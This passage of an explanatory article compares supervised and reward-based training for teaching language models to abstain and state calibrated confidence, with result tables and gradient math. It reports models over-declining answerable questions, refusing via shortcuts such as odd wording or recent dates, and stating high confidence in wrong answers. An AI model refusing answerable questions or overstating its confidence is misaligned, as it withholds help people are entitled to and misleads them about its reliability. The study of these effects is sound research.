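According to The Decoder, Schulman expected that imitating example answers would teach a model how to express uncertainty, admit an error or question a premise, and that rewards would teach it when to do so.

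Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. Their reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response is right, five are wrong and two abstain, the average is −0.5, and abstaining becomes more likely. If five are right, one is wrong and two abstain, the average is 0.5, and abstaining becomes less likely.

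The researchers used the stricter form of R-Tuning as the supervised alternative. It makes "I don't know" the training answer to any question for which all 256 samples were wrong. The table gives average results, in per cent, on four sets of factual questions for two models that had already been through assistant training. The models answered without access to documents.

| Further training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
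|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Reward of 1 if right, −1 otherwise | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

These results support both explanations of guessing. Fine-tuning on correct answers removed abstention entirely, and so did a reward that treated abstentions as errors. Changing either the training answers or the reward brought abstention back.

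Llama's results also support Schulman's division of labour. Llama declined almost equally often after R-Tuning and after training with the three-level reward, but on different questions. Of the questions it attempted, it got 60% right after the reward training, compared with 37% after R-Tuning and 38% before any further training. R-Tuning had therefore taught the model to decline without making its attempts more reliable.

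The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation. R-Tuning trained the model to answer any question it had got right even once in 256 attempts, whereas the reward discouraged answering questions that the model would get wrong more than half the time. A stricter cut-off might have prevented some of R-Tuning's wrong answers. But the loose cut-off doesn't explain the loss of right answers, since R-Tuning never trained the model to decline a question it had answered correctly. Fine-tuning itself may explain much of that loss, because training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's score by 7 points.

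Kang and colleagues' relabelling experiment showed that imitation can still teach a model when to abstain, at least on questions like those in its training data. But R-Tuning's labels record what the model knew before training, so they can become outdated if training changes what it knows. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's current answers throughout training.

Rewards are harder to design for long responses. Schulman pointed out that a hundred-line response may contain a single error, and that a reward model trained on rankings indicates which of two responses is better but not by how much. Rewards have succeeded most clearly with short answers that a program or another model could mark as right or wrong, as in both experiments described here.

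### Confidence that starts too high

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined the confidence that three reasoning models stated before any calibration training. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and they stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

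They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on maths problems with the reward that Damani and colleagues had used. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't rise. The model shifted between a few high confidence scores until the average was about right, but it didn't learn to give wrong answers lower scores. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from one set of test problems to a harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

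The mathematics resembles that of a model that has almost stopped abstaining. If the model states confidence level $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on its tendency to do so is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's score for that level, $u_i$ the average reward it earns and $J$ the average over all levels. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and a model that states either 90% or 30%. If it states the two figures equally often, the push towards 30% is 0.09. If it states 30% only once in a hundred responses, the push is 0.0036, or 25 times weaker.

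Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise with the same reward. They started from a base model, whereas Qwen3-8B had already been through assistant training, which may have narrowed the range of figures it stated. The two studies also used different questions, so the starting point may not fully explain the difference in results.

Wang and colleagues add a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reward-based training. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 15 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 65% for those and 15% for the other 35, which averages to the success rate of 30%. The researchers then select the same number of responses for each target, so that the model practises stating low confidence as often as high. The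 model learns to state its confidence from all the responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

With this preparation, five reinforcement learning methods improved calibration and the ranking of right and wrong answers, at similar accuracy. This fits well with Schulman's division of labour, because the examples give the model a range of confidence levels to state and the rewards adjust when it uses them. But the examples already contain information about when to be unsure, since each target depends on the model's own results, and Qwen3-8B had not learned this from rewards alone.

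The extra stage can make a model less accurate outside the subject it is trained on. When Damani and colleagues prepared a model for maths with 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, its AUROC on maths problems rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the preparation and 47.8% for the base model. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew.

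### What abstention costs

A model that declines more often also loses right answers. R-Tuning cut Qwen2.5-7B's right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. On the hardest of the four sets, the model declined to answer 96.5% of the questions and got 1.4% right, down from 7.9%. The three-level reward lost fewer right answers, but both models still gave fewer than before. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the use. For a doctor checking a dose, a missing answer may be much less harmful than a wrong one, while someone looking for ideas may prefer a guess.

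Models can also learn to decline for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the wording of questions LLaMA-13B got wrong on an exam benchmark was much harder for it to predict than the wording of those it got right. GPT-3.5, a different model, also gave more varied answers to the questions LLaMA-13B got wrong. A model could therefore fit many of the "unsure" labels by recognising questions that look odd or are hard for everyone, without drawing on its own knowledge. This would work well enough on the exam, but questions about Kalai's birthday and Einstein's are worded the same way apart from the name. The refusals that Kazei tied to recent dates show a similar shortcut in a finished model.

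Such shortcuts would make restraint fail on new subjects, and transfer is uneven. Zhang and colleagues tested how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in subjects outside the training data. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and did worse in two. The largest model gained 10 to 13 points, so scale may help. After Damani and colleagues' training, the model's calibration error was 3 points on the trained task but 21 on other tests, where it also gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

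These drawbacks make a low error rate hard to judge by itself. To match a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest on one benchmark in November 2026, a model that got 45% of the questions right would have to decline about half of them, while one that got 70% right would decline between 25% and 30%. The second model would be far more useful, though both would have the same hallucination rate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to print a calibration score beside accuracy, and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in method. Leaderboards could just as easily add a column for abstentions, because any benchmark that separates wrong answers from refusals already has the numbers.
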